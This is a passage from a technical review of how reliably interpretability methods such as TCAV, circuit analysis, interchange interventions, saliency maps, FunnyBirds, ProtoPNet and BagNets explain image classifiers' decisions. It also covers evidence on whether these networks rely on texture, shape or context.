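and almost all of this sensitivity comes from grass. Repeating the test against new random pictures wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the same examples would lead to a similar mixture each time. A variation on the method, relative TCAV, can help. It learns a direction that distinguishes two chosen concepts from each other. If an investigator compares dogs' legs on lawns with empty lawns, the direction has much less reason to include grass.

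A derivative describes a tiny step from the picture's current activations, whereas an explanation usually concerns what would happen without the part. The two can differ completely. Suppose that

dog = min(4, 2 × face + 2 × tail)

and both features have the value 2. The sum is 8, so the logit stays at its limit of 4, and a small change in either feature has no effect. The sensitivity to both is zero, but if both features were absent, the logit would fall from 4 to 0. Ablating them one at a time would miss this too, so only removing both reveals that the network relies on them.

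### Reading a car detector from its weights

Investigators can also examine how a network combines its features. Olah and colleagues describe a car detector in InceptionV1 that uses earlier window and wheel features to detect windows above wheels. Among the examples here, this is the strongest evidence that a network detects an object by combining its parts, because the weights specify how the parts are arranged as well as which parts are present.

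To read such a connection, the researchers take two features they think they understand and examine the weights between them. In a 5-by-5 filter, these weights form a grid, with one weight for each position. A positive weight means that the earlier feature excites the later one when it appears at that position, and a negative weight means that it inhibits the later one. For a curve detector in InceptionV1, the large positive weights from an earlier detector of smaller curves lie along a curve, so the later detector responds to small curves that together form a large one. In the car detector, the researchers would look for high weights from the window feature near the top of the grid and from the wheel feature near the bottom.

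InceptionV1 complicates this slightly, because many of its connections run in two stages. The first compresses the layer's filters into a smaller number, and the second applies the grid. Olah and colleagues multiply the stages together:

W(c, u, v) = Σ B(m, u, v) · A(m, c)

Here A(m, c) is the weight from the earlier filter c to the compressed filter m, B(m, u, v) is the weight from m to the later filter at position (u, v), and the sum is over the compressed filters. The formula omits the step between the stages that replaces negative values with zero, so the grid approximates the real connection.

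The network uses its weights to compute its answer, so they are better evidence than a correlation between wheels and cars. They also make testable predictions possible. For example, windows below wheels should excite the car detector less than the same parts in their usual arrangement.

The weights between features are hard to interpret unless the features are labelled correctly. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes two difficult steps: understanding all the neurons correctly, then understanding the weights between them. If the "wheel" filter also responds to legs and paws, as one of the AlexNet filters did, a large weight from it could mean several things. Olah and colleagues note that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, there are 25 possible connections between those meanings, and the investigator can't separate them. The researchers also don't fully understand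 many of the smaller weights, which could together have a significant effect.

The researchers also built a curve-detecting circuit by setting its weights by hand, using only their understanding of how the network detects curves. It behaved much like the original circuit. Doing the same for cars would be a demanding test of the claim that the car detector is built from windows and wheels.

A car detector in the middle of the network is also only an intermediate step in the classification. According to *Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*, a set of notes on the original essay, the network combines wheels, windows and the car body into a car feature, then spreads that feature across other units (superposition). To explain why a photograph was classified as a sports car, someone would have to trace the feature through those units to the sports car logit.

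Few such cases have a published trace. The 2020 essay's main examples are curves, dog heads and cars, all from one network. The circuits it covers often have fewer than a dozen features. The essay describes its general claims as speculative and its work as having "only scratched the surface of understanding a single vision model".

### Maps that can find any algorithm

Exchanging features between inputs lets researchers test a whole hypothesis about how a network classifies images. Suppose a network classifies an animal as a dog if it detects a tail and as a cat if it doesn't. To test this hypothesis, an experimenter runs the network on a picture without a tail and replaces the activations thought to represent a tail with those from a picture that has one. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change from "cat" to "dog". The share of exchanges that produce the predicted answer is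 called the interchange intervention accuracy.

The information about tails may be spread over many filters, so the experimenter needs an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the layer's activations into a new list of numbers. One group of these numbers should represent the tail. The experimenter exchanges that group, reverses the map and runs the rest of the network. A program adjusts the map until the exchanges give the predicted answers as often as possible.

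Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, this test can confirm any hypothesis about any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as digital pictures can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
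- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the steps of the hypothesised algorithm.
- The network already gives the same answers as the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Since every input has its own activations, a flexible enough map can identify which two inputs took part in an exchange. The experimenter can then reverse the map to produce activations that lead to whatever answer the hypothesis requires. Because the map then works like a table of answers, its success is not evidence of how the network normally decides. On pictures where every dog has a tail and stands on grass, such a map could confirm the tail hypothesis for a network that relies only on grass.

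Sutter and colleagues give reasons to think that the second assumption holds, at least before training, for transformers, the design behind most language models. It may be less clear whether it holds for convolutional networks, because max pooling might erase a tiny change to a picture.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that a program can find it. The researchers therefore tried to learn maps for small networks that decide whether two pairs of inputs are alike in the same way. Linear maps worked worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network computes each comparison. This difference disappeared with flexible maps. Flexible maps also reached more than 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

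The results were more extreme for Pythia, a family of language models that had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Flexible maps matched the hypothesised algorithm perfectly even in untrained models, and also did well in small trained models that couldn't do the task.

One answer is to allow only linear maps. For the largest model, with 410 million parameters, these maps came close to a perfect match only once training was complete, and their success roughly followed the model's own ability. However, linear maps suit only information that the network stores linearly, and other research suggests that some information is stored in other ways. The researchers know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

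Another answer is to test the map on new material. The flexible map failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. For an image classifier, an investigator could learn the map on some breeds of dog and test it on others. The investigator could also run the same search on an untrained network, since a map that succeeds there can't depend on anything the network learned.

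### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that even linear maps can be too flexible. A linear map can combine a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. This combination, which they call a parasite feature, passes the exchange test even though the network never connects the two directions.

The invented network with two features and a dog logit of 3a₁ makes this easy to see. Let a₂, which the network ignores, be 1 when there is a tail and 0 otherwise. Now define a linear map with two new numbers:

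"tail" = a₂ and rest = a₁ − 2a₂

Reversing the map gives a₂ = "tail" and a₁ = rest + 2 × "tail". In a picture without a tail, a₁ and a₂ are both 0. If an experimenter replaces its "tail" value with the value of 1 from another picture and leaves the rest at 0, reversing the map gives a₁ = 2, and the dog logit rises from 0 to 6. The logit rises because the map converts the change in "tail" into a change in a₁, although the experimenter appears to have made the classifier see a dog by inserting a tail. Changing a₂ directly leaves the logit at 0.

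The theorem for linear maps assumes that some direction separates inputs that have the feature from inputs that don't, that moving the activations far enough along some direction switches the output, and that the two groups of inputs are compact and far enough apart. The map can then enlarge the difference between the groups enough to change the output, while keeping the differences within each group too small to change it. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result, under stricter assumptions, for maps that can only rotate the activations.

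They tested this on language models, not image classifiers. In Pythia-1b, they looked for a deliberately absurd rule in which a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine one takes "are". In Llama-3.1-8B, they looked for the step of carrying the one in two-digit addition, which a benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed as a plausible feature. When the model adds 27 and 64, an exchange that removes the carried one should change the answer from 91 to 81. In both cases, a rotation followed by a linear map of just two numbers produced strong effects on the outputs, while rotations alone were much less successful.

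For the addition task, they then removed the two directions found with the map, which were supposed to contain an essential step. The model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random directions left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points, so the drop may be real, but it is tiny. The researchers acknowledge that the model might have compensated for the loss, as with any ablation.

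They also suggest plotting the inputs and outputs in the map's two dimensions to spot a parasite feature. For the absurd rule and the carried rule, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the outputs. For a real rule, that singular subjects take singular verbs, the two directions could line up, and each group of inputs already lay in the region that produces its own answer. In the invented dog network, such a plot would show that pictures with and without tails differ along a₂, while the answer changes along a₁.

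Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such cases. Sutter and colleagues recount an earlier dispute in which Makelov and colleagues called an exchange unfaithful if it works through directions that the rest of the network ignores. Wu and colleagues replied that a real representation may lie partly along such directions. Sutter and colleagues argue that a parasite feature is a problem because it joins two causally unrelated directions, but they admit that "unrelated" is hard to define inside a network. For gender and verb number, we can use grammar to decide whether the two are related. Tails and grass are harder to separate, because a classifier trained on dogs in parks may have learned to use them together.

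## Comparing explanations with what happens when parts are removed

Tests inside a network depend on finding the right features first. A more direct way to check an explanation such as "because of its tail" is to remove the tail from the image and measure how far the class score falls. If the explanation ranks the tail above the other parts, removing it should cause the largest drop. An attribution map is worth testing this way only if it depends on what the network has learned.

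### Maps that survive random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the final layer and working back toward the input, and redrew the attribution maps at each step. Random weights contain nothing the network learned, so a map that explains the network's decisions should change.

Grad-CAM maps and plain gradient maps changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which developed from Zeiler and Fergus's method of running a network backwards, stayed the same however many layers were randomised. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without any training. A person could still name the beak, wings and tail in such a map of a bird.

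In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The shape of a handwritten 0 does not predict its shuffled label, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

Some methods multiply each pixel's value by its gradient, so their maps can keep the shape of the object even when the gradients are random. Take four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1. If a trained network has gradients of 0.3, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the map is 0, 0, 0.5, 0.4. With random gradients of −0.1, 0.6, −0.5 and 0.7, it is 0, 0, −0.5, 0.7. The third pixel's sign changes, but both maps highlight the last two pixels. Adebayo and colleagues found this pattern in real networks, where the outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised several blocks of layers.

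The outcome of the test also depends on the pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes pictures with several objects, only one of which determines the class. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in these pictures, and its maps for the trained network looked clearly different from its maps for a random one. It may therefore fail on ordinary pictures partly because they have only one prominent object.

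Even a wrong explanation can pass the test. If someone reversed every Grad-CAM map, so that the least important regions became the brightest, the reversed maps would still change with the weights.

### What blacking out a part leaves behind

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues estimated the importance of parts by blacking them out in photographs. This has two side effects, which bias the estimate in opposite directions.

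The first is that blacking out exactly the pixels of a part, such as a dog's tail, leaves its silhouette. A network that recognises tails by their outline may still respond to the black shape, so the score hardly falls and the tail seems unimportant.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this kind of leak for tests that retrain the classifier on the altered pictures. Let C be the class, M the shape and position of the removed area, and x′ the altered picture. Then

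I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The left side determines how well the retrained classifier can do. The first term on the right is what the test should measure, the information in the remaining pixels. The second is the information in the removed area's shape and position. The third cancels the second if the altered picture hides where the removal took place, but it is zero if the removed area is plainly visible.

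For example, suppose the two classes are "object on the left" and "object on the right", and an explanation correctly marks the object. After the object is blacked out, only the position of the black area reveals the class. A classifier retrained on these images would be right every time, so the object's pixels would wrongly appear unimportant. A network that isn't retrained can't learn what the black areas mean, but it may still respond to one that resembles something it already recognises.

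Removing a part also makes the picture unnatural, which can make the part seem more important than it is. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small square patches of ImageNet photographs and gave the altered photographs to a ResNet-50. With half of each picture missing, the network's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first. If blacking out a dog's tail lowers the "dog" score, the cause may therefore be the black area rather than the missing tail.

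Removing parts of a picture can be useless as a test of explanations. Jain and colleagues explained a ResNet-50's predictions with LIME, a method that blanks out regions of a picture in many combinations and scores each region by its effect. They removed the highest-scoring regions and recorded how often the network's prediction changed. They repeated the test on the same network using explanations of a second ResNet-50, explanations of a different kind of network, and random explanations. The predictions changed at about the same rate in all four cases.

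Researchers have tried several remedies. When Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on pictures with half the patches missing, removing patches affected its predictions much less. But this training produces a different network, so the test no longer applies to the original. Vision transformers process a picture as a set of patches and can leave some out, but convolutional networks need a complete grid of pixels. Rong and colleagues' method, ROAD, needs no retraining and fills the removed area with values that make its shape hard to recover.

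ROAD is still used, for example in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), which adds it to the usual deletion tests because the shape of the removed pixels leaks information. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) points out that ROAD still uses the explanation to choose which areas to remove. It also reports that simple processing unrelated to the network can affect a map's score.

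### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoided both side effects by using computer-rendered cartoon birds with five removable parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. To remove a tail, a program renders the scene again without it, so the background appears where the tail was.

The researchers designed 4 beaks, 6 wings, 4 feet, 3 eyes and 9 tails, and randomly chose 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations as species. They rendered 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

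A bird without a tail would still be unusual input for a network trained only on complete birds. Half of the training pictures therefore had a random selection of parts removed, anywhere from none to all five. If the remaining parts fitted several species, all of those counted as correct. The tested networks had learned from incomplete birds from the start, which avoids the problem of retraining a network just for the test.

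Hesse and colleagues tested 24 pairings of a network and an explanation method. To compare different kinds of explanation, they converted each into one importance score per part. For an attribution map, this score was the total attribution inside the part's outline. They then removed each part in turn, recorded how far the logit for the correct species fell, and compared the ranking of parts by this drop with their ranking by importance score.

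Suppose an explanation ranks the parts beak, wings, tail, feet, eyes, and the measured drops rank them tail, beak, wings, eyes, feet.

| Part | Rank in the explanation | Rank by measured drop | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Wings | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Tail | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Feet | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Eyes | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. With n parts and no ties,

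ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 8) / (5 × 24) = 0.6

where d is the difference between a part's two ranks. The single-deletion score rescales this to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 + ρ) / 2 = 0.8

A score of 0.5 means that the two rankings are unrelated. The researchers averaged ρ over all the test pictures before rescaling it.

### Important parts in the wrong order

The methods were often good at identifying sets of important parts. One test removed every part that an explanation marked as unimportant and checked whether the network still gave the same answer. The table compares some of these results with the single-deletion scores. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients as the picture goes from blank to complete in steps, while RISE repeatedly covers random areas and records the effect. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

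| Method | Network | Same answer from the important parts alone | Single-deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | VGG16 | 97% | 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 74% | 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients | VGG16 | 92% | 0.67 |
| Integrated Gradients | ResNet-50 | 94% | 0.59 |
| RISE | ViT-B/16 | 71% | 0.79 |

For ResNet-50, the parts that Integrated Gradients picked out were enough for the network to give the same answer 94% of the time, but the method's ranking of the parts was barely related to the drops measured when each part was removed (ρ = 0.18). Across the pairings of network and explanation method, the single-deletion scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.79 and averaged about 0.65, equivalent to ρ = 0.3. These figures exclude LIME, which here only marks areas as important or unimportant, and a prototype network whose published score was wrong. Hesse and colleagues conclude that every method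 they tested is weak on correctness, as this score measures it.

So if an explanation names the beak and the tail, both may well matter, but the further claim "mostly because of the beak" is less trustworthy. Grad-CAM also did much better on one network than on another, so a method's good result on VGG16 doesn't show that it will do well on ResNet-50.

The researchers chose the cutoff for an "important" part that best balanced including relevant parts against leaving out irrelevant ones, which favours the methods. The single-deletion score may be too harsh, because total heat favours large parts and a ranking doesn't reflect the size of the drops. Swapping two parts that are adjacent in the ranking lowers a picture's score by 0.05, whether their drops are 5 and 1 or 0.02 and 0.01.

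Hesse and colleagues compare their cartoon birds to a laboratory experiment and acknowledge that the birds don't fully represent natural images. A good score on the cartoons might not hold for photographs of dogs, but a poor score is more worrying, because the cartoons have clearly separated parts and the networks classified 94% to 100% of them correctly.

### What single removals miss

Imagine a classifier that needs to see a face or legs, but not both:

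dog = 4 × max(face, legs)

If both features are 1, the logit is 4. Removing only the face or only the legs leaves it at 4, so each part gets an importance of zero, even though removing both lowers the logit to 0.

Testing the parts together solves this problem, but one number per part cannot describe the result. The table compares this classifier with one that adds its evidence, 2 × face + 2 × legs, and one that needs both parts, 4 × min(face, legs). The last column shows the average drop that each part causes when the parts are removed one after the other, in both possible orders.

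| The classifier needs | Drop without face | Drop without legs | Drop without both | Average drop per part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face or legs | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| The sum of the evidence | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Face and legs | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The average shows that the parts matter in all three cases, but not whether one part could replace the other. A user who wants to know how hiding a dog's legs would affect its classification needs the separate drops.

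Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their single-deletion score assumes the network processes each part individually, which may not be true. They argue that it is too early to test anything more complicated, because most explanation methods also give one number per part. BagNet, the method with the best overall result, is a network that adds up evidence from small patches, and they suggest that its structure may suit this kind of explanation.

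The assumption could well fail for these birds, because four parts are usually enough to identify the species. If the 50 species were drawn at random from the 2,592 combinations, about 86% should still be unique without the tail, and about 96% without the eyes. When a species is still unique without a part, the correct answer stays the same, and training rewards a network for giving it. Networks trained on real photographs may also accept any of several sets of patches as evidence for a class.

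A correct explanation can therefore get a poor score. Suppose a network recognises a species by either its beak or its tail, and gets a little extra evidence from the wings, feet and eyes, in decreasing order of importance. Removing the beak or the tail alone changes nothing, so the measured ranking puts them joint last. An explanation that ranks them first and second, followed by the wings, feet and eyes, has a ρ of −0.56 and a score of 0.22. With five parts that can each be present or removed, there are only 32 versions of each bird, so researchers could render and test them all.

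Even a complete set of removals, like an attribution map, shows only that the classifier's answer depends on a region of the picture, not which feature responds to that region. Rendered images of birds would help to find the feature, because an investigator could change the tail's colour without changing its shape, see which features respond, and then ablate them.

### Building the parts into the classifier

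Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that researchers should stop relying on post hoc explanations where decisions have serious consequences. A completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the network and could replace it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong about some inputs.

This argument applies to explanations meant to replace the network. A narrower statement, such as "removing the tail lowers this score more than removing any other part", can be exactly true even though it leaves out almost everything else about the network.

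Rudin's second point is harder to answer. An explanation can predict a system's outputs almost perfectly and still give the wrong reasons for them. Her example is a program that uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data she discusses, so a rule based on race might reproduce the predictions fairly well even though the program never uses it. Similarly, a rule based on legs and tails could match the outputs of a dog classifier that relies on grass.

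Rudin proposes using models that people can understand from the start. She rejects the common belief that such models must be less accurate, and notes that a chart of this trade-off in DARPA's 2016 call for proposals wasn't based on any data. Her example for image classification is ProtoPNet, which she helped develop (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018, *This Looks Like That*). It compares patches of a new picture with prototypes, which are patches from the training pictures, and calculates its answer from the similarities.

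ProtoPNet begins with the layers of an ordinary convolutional network, which turn the picture into a 7-by-7 grid of feature lists. It compares each list with stored prototypes, 10 for each class, and keeps the best match for each prototype:

similarity = max over positions of log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here d is the distance between the two lists, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. In one example, the head of a clay-coloured sparrow had a similarity of 3.954 to a prototype of its own species and 1.447 to one of a Brewer's sparrow. These values correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. The logit for each species is a weighted sum of all the similarities.

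Training has three stages:

1. The program adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes, so that every picture has a patch close to a prototype of its own class, and its patches stay far from the prototypes of other classes.
2. It replaces each prototype with the closest feature list from a training picture of the same class, so that people can look at the corresponding patch.
3. It adjusts the weights that connect the similarities to the classes.

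The network computes its answer only from the image's similarities to the prototypes. But the training pictures have no labels for parts, so it is a person who decides that a prototype shows a "head", and it is an open question whether the match depends on heads at all.

### Prototypes that don't match parts

Hesse and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on their cartoon birds and examined 1,000 patches that it had matched with prototypes. Only 510 touched the same part as their prototype, such as a beak in both, and another 26.3% touched no part at all. The test was generous, because a patch only had to touch the part, and 18.5% of the patches contained four or five parts. The explanation "this looks like that" is not much help when the patch and the prototype show different parts.

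They also reported a single-deletion score of 0.24 for ProtoPNet, by far the lowest in the comparison. This is suspiciously low, since random rankings would average 0.5. It corresponds to a ρ of −0.52, meaning the explanations tended to rank the parts in reverse order.

In *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) first suspected the way Hesse and colleagues had converted the prototypes into importance scores. Hesse and colleagues had drawn a box around each matching region and given everything inside it the same value, even if the box covered almost the whole bird. Opłatek and colleagues used ProtoPNet's more detailed similarity maps instead and got 0.73 with their own version of the experiment.

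When the original code became available, Opłatek and colleagues found a mistake in it. Correcting the mistake raised the score from 0.24 to 0.75 with the boxes unchanged, and using similarity maps raised it to 0.83, higher than any other score in the original comparison. However, the 0.83 comes from a ProtoPNet built on ResNet-50. In their own experiments, versions built on VGG19 and DenseNet-169 scored only 0.48 and 0.49, so those versions' rankings were unrelated to the measured drops.

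Opłatek and colleagues did not re-examine the count of 510 patches, which measures something different from the corrected score. ProtoPNet's similarity maps might mostly highlight the parts that matter, even if many of the individual matches make no sense to a person.

The highlighted region may also be misleading. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) points out that ProtoPNet calculates its similarities late in the network, where receptive fields are large. A match highlighted on the beak can therefore depend on other areas of the picture. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) also calls how ProtoPNet locates its prototypes dubious, and proposes a version that calculates exactly which pixels each value depends on.

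Even a perfectly located patch can match for several reasons. A blue wing may match another wing because of its shape, feathers or colour. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) therefore illustrates each prototype with several patches. If all of them are the same shade of blue but only some show wings, colour is the better explanation. A person still has to work out what the patches share, just as when naming a filter from the pictures that activate it most strongly.

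### Contributions that add up to the logit

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, describe a classifier whose explanations add up exactly to its logits. It uses a different calculation from ordinary filters, called a B-cos transform:

output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

Here w is a list of weights scaled to length 1, x is the input, cos(w, x) measures how closely w and x point in the same direction, and B is a fixed number. Without added constants, each layer multiplies its input by weights that depend on the picture. The layers therefore combine into one multiplication, which researchers can split into separate contributions.

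They insert a sparse autoencoder between two layers and pass only its rebuilt activations on to the rest of the network. Everything that reaches the later layers thus comes from the autoencoder's features, which the researchers call concepts:

logit = Σ contribution(k)

where the sum runs over the concepts k. For a picture of a school bus, a concept for the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the "school bus" logit. On ImageNet, adding the autoencoder lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points. As with a concept layer on a frozen network, the explanation is exact only for the new system.

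Contributions that add up exactly to the output also don't give the effect of removing a concept. For example, a B-cos unit with B = 2 might have weights of 0.6 for "face" and 0.8 for "legs". If the inputs are 3 and 4, they point in the same direction as the weights, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, of which the legs contribute 3.2. Without the legs, the input is (3, 0) and the cosine falls to 0.6, so the output is 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08. Removing the legs lowers the output by 3.92 rather than 3.2, because it also reduces the face's contribution.

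Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested the contributions by deleting concepts from the activations, starting with the concept that contributed most. The logit and overall accuracy fell faster in this order than in orders based on earlier measures of importance. In one layer, accuracy fell sharply after only a few deletions because a small group of concepts contributed to every decision. The contributions still gave the better order when the researchers kept that group in place. This is good evidence that the contributions identify concepts the classifier depends on, although concepts that can replace each other remain difficult to rank.

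The concepts don't have to be parts, and they come without names. Some fit no part label, such as one for the blaze on a dog's face. The researchers examined a basketball photograph that the system classified as volleyball, and found four concepts that supported both answers. Looking at the pictures, they described these as balls, jerseys, people in shirts, and limbs. They then named the concepts with CLIP-Dissect, picking the best of its top three suggestions for each. The chosen names were "balls" and "jerseys" for the first two, but "rugby" for the people in shirts and "flexible" for the limbs.

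## Evidence for textures, patches and context instead of parts

A classifier can classify dogs correctly without using their parts. It might respond to the texture of the fur, to small patches that happen to lie on a leg, or to the lawn behind the dog. Ordinary photographs show all of these together with the face, legs and tail, so researchers have had to make pictures that separate them.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

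In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated texture from shape with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They made 1,280 pictures that each combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, using 16 categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and car. All four networks in the study could classify the original shape and texture pictures correctly.

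In one picture, a cat had the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and almost all the rest to a lemur and a black swan. Across the whole set of pictures, ResNet-50 followed the texture in 77.9% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. VGG-16 did so in 82.8%, GoogLeNet in 68.8% and AlexNet in 57.1%, whereas people followed the shape in 95.9% of theirs. These percentages exclude many answers that matched neither.

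The preference for texture comes from the training pictures, not the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped predict the class, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its share of shape answers was 81%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet.

A user who believed that ResNet-50 recognises cats by the shapes of their ears and legs would have expected it to answer "cat" for the repainted cat. However, the wrong answer doesn't prove that the network ignores these shapes. Suppose that

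cat = 3 × cat parts + 4 × cat fur

elephant = 3 × elephant parts + 4 × elephant skin

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not, and every other class has a logit of 1. The repainted cat gets 3 for "cat" and 4 for "elephant", so the experiment counts the answer as a texture decision. But if someone removes the fur without adding elephant skin, "cat" still wins with 3. The network prefers texture when the two conflict, yet it can do without texture.

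### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction between preference and reliance, and also criticises the pictures used in the test. The textures included colours and small shapes. For bottles, Geirhos and colleagues had used pictures of many bottles side by side, so a network that recognised bottles by their necks would have seemed to prefer texture. Style transfer also spread the texture over the background, so it covered more of the picture than the shape did. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

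Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also disrupted local shape (the shapes of parts). They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and some of the convolutional networks kept.

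| Viewer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training can reduce this reliance. In a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, recognition depended more on local shape than on texture for 88% of them. The exceptions matter for explanations of single pictures. Recognition of zebras depended unusually little on local shape, and recognition of Chesapeake Bay retrievers depended unusually strongly on texture. Networks trained on aerial photographs relied much more on texture than those trained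 on everyday objects.

The comparison between 28% and 80% is less fair than it looks, because Burgert and colleagues removed far more shape than texture. On a scale where the original picture scores 1, they measured 0.18 for shape after the 6-by-6 shuffle, but 0.52 for texture after a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one in the comparison. A stronger filter might have done more damage. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces, as they acknowledge, and modern training may help partly because it includes similar alterations. They also found that networks performed better with only shape left than with only texture, which supports their conclusion, but the other cues were hard to remove completely in this test too.

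Both studies found that small details matter more to the ordinary ResNet-50 than the overall outline, so they disagree less about that network than their titles suggest. A bottle's neck can count as texture in one experiment and as local shape in the other. The newer result is more favourable to part-based explanations, but a 6-by-6 grid cuts up eyes, legs and the outline of the back together, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show which of them the network needed.

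If the network relies on fur, the explanation "this is a cat because it has a tail" is false even when the heat map is brightest on the tail. An investigator could test the explanation by changing the tail's texture while keeping its outline, then changing the outline while keeping the fur. If the cat score depends on the fur and hardly changes with the outline, the explanation should mention fur instead of a tail. Neither study tested individual parts this way.

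### Patches without an arrangement

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built classifiers that cannot combine a face with legs. Their BagNets, which did well on the cartoon birds, are versions of ResNet-50 in which most of the 3-by-3 filters are only one pixel wide. This limits the receptive field of the last features to a patch of 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. The network scores each patch separately and averages the results:

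logit = (1/N) Σ w · f(p)

Here f(p) is the list of features for patch p, w is the list of weights for the class, and N is the number of patches. Reordering the patches does not change the average.

With 17-pixel patches, the network ranked the correct class in its top five for 80.5% of ImageNet pictures, about as often as AlexNet did. With 33-pixel patches, which each cover about 2% of a picture, it did so for 87.6%. Geirhos and colleagues report 70.0% for 9-pixel patches and 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. So small patches contain most of the information a network needs to classify ImageNet pictures, even without any information about how the patches fit together.

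Many of the most influential patches contain parts. For animals, the eyes and legs were important, and BagNets detected flamingos by their beaks. But a patch can contain a piece of a leg without the network treating it as a leg. If a dog's leg is 20 pixels wide and 80 pixels long, no 17-pixel patch can contain all of it. A network with patches of that size adds up evidence from many overlapping pieces, perhaps brown fur bordering green grass, and the total would be the same if those pieces were scattered over the lawn instead of forming a leg.

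Small parts are a harder case, because an eye can fit into one patch. A BagNet could have an eye detector, but it would give an eye printed on a cushion the same weight as one in a dog's face. In Brendel and Bethge's example, a picture of five unconnected wheels would provide more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of one, since the network ignores whether there is a frame or a saddle.

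Ordinary networks resemble BagNets to different degrees. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled pictures with an algorithm that roughly preserves local patterns, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled pictures much harder to recognise. The algorithm doesn't work for ResNets, so the researchers also masked separate patches of each picture, first one at a time and then all together. If the patches contribute independently, the changes in the logit from masking each patch should add up to the change from masking them all. For VGG-16, they nearly added up when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper networks showed stronger interactions.

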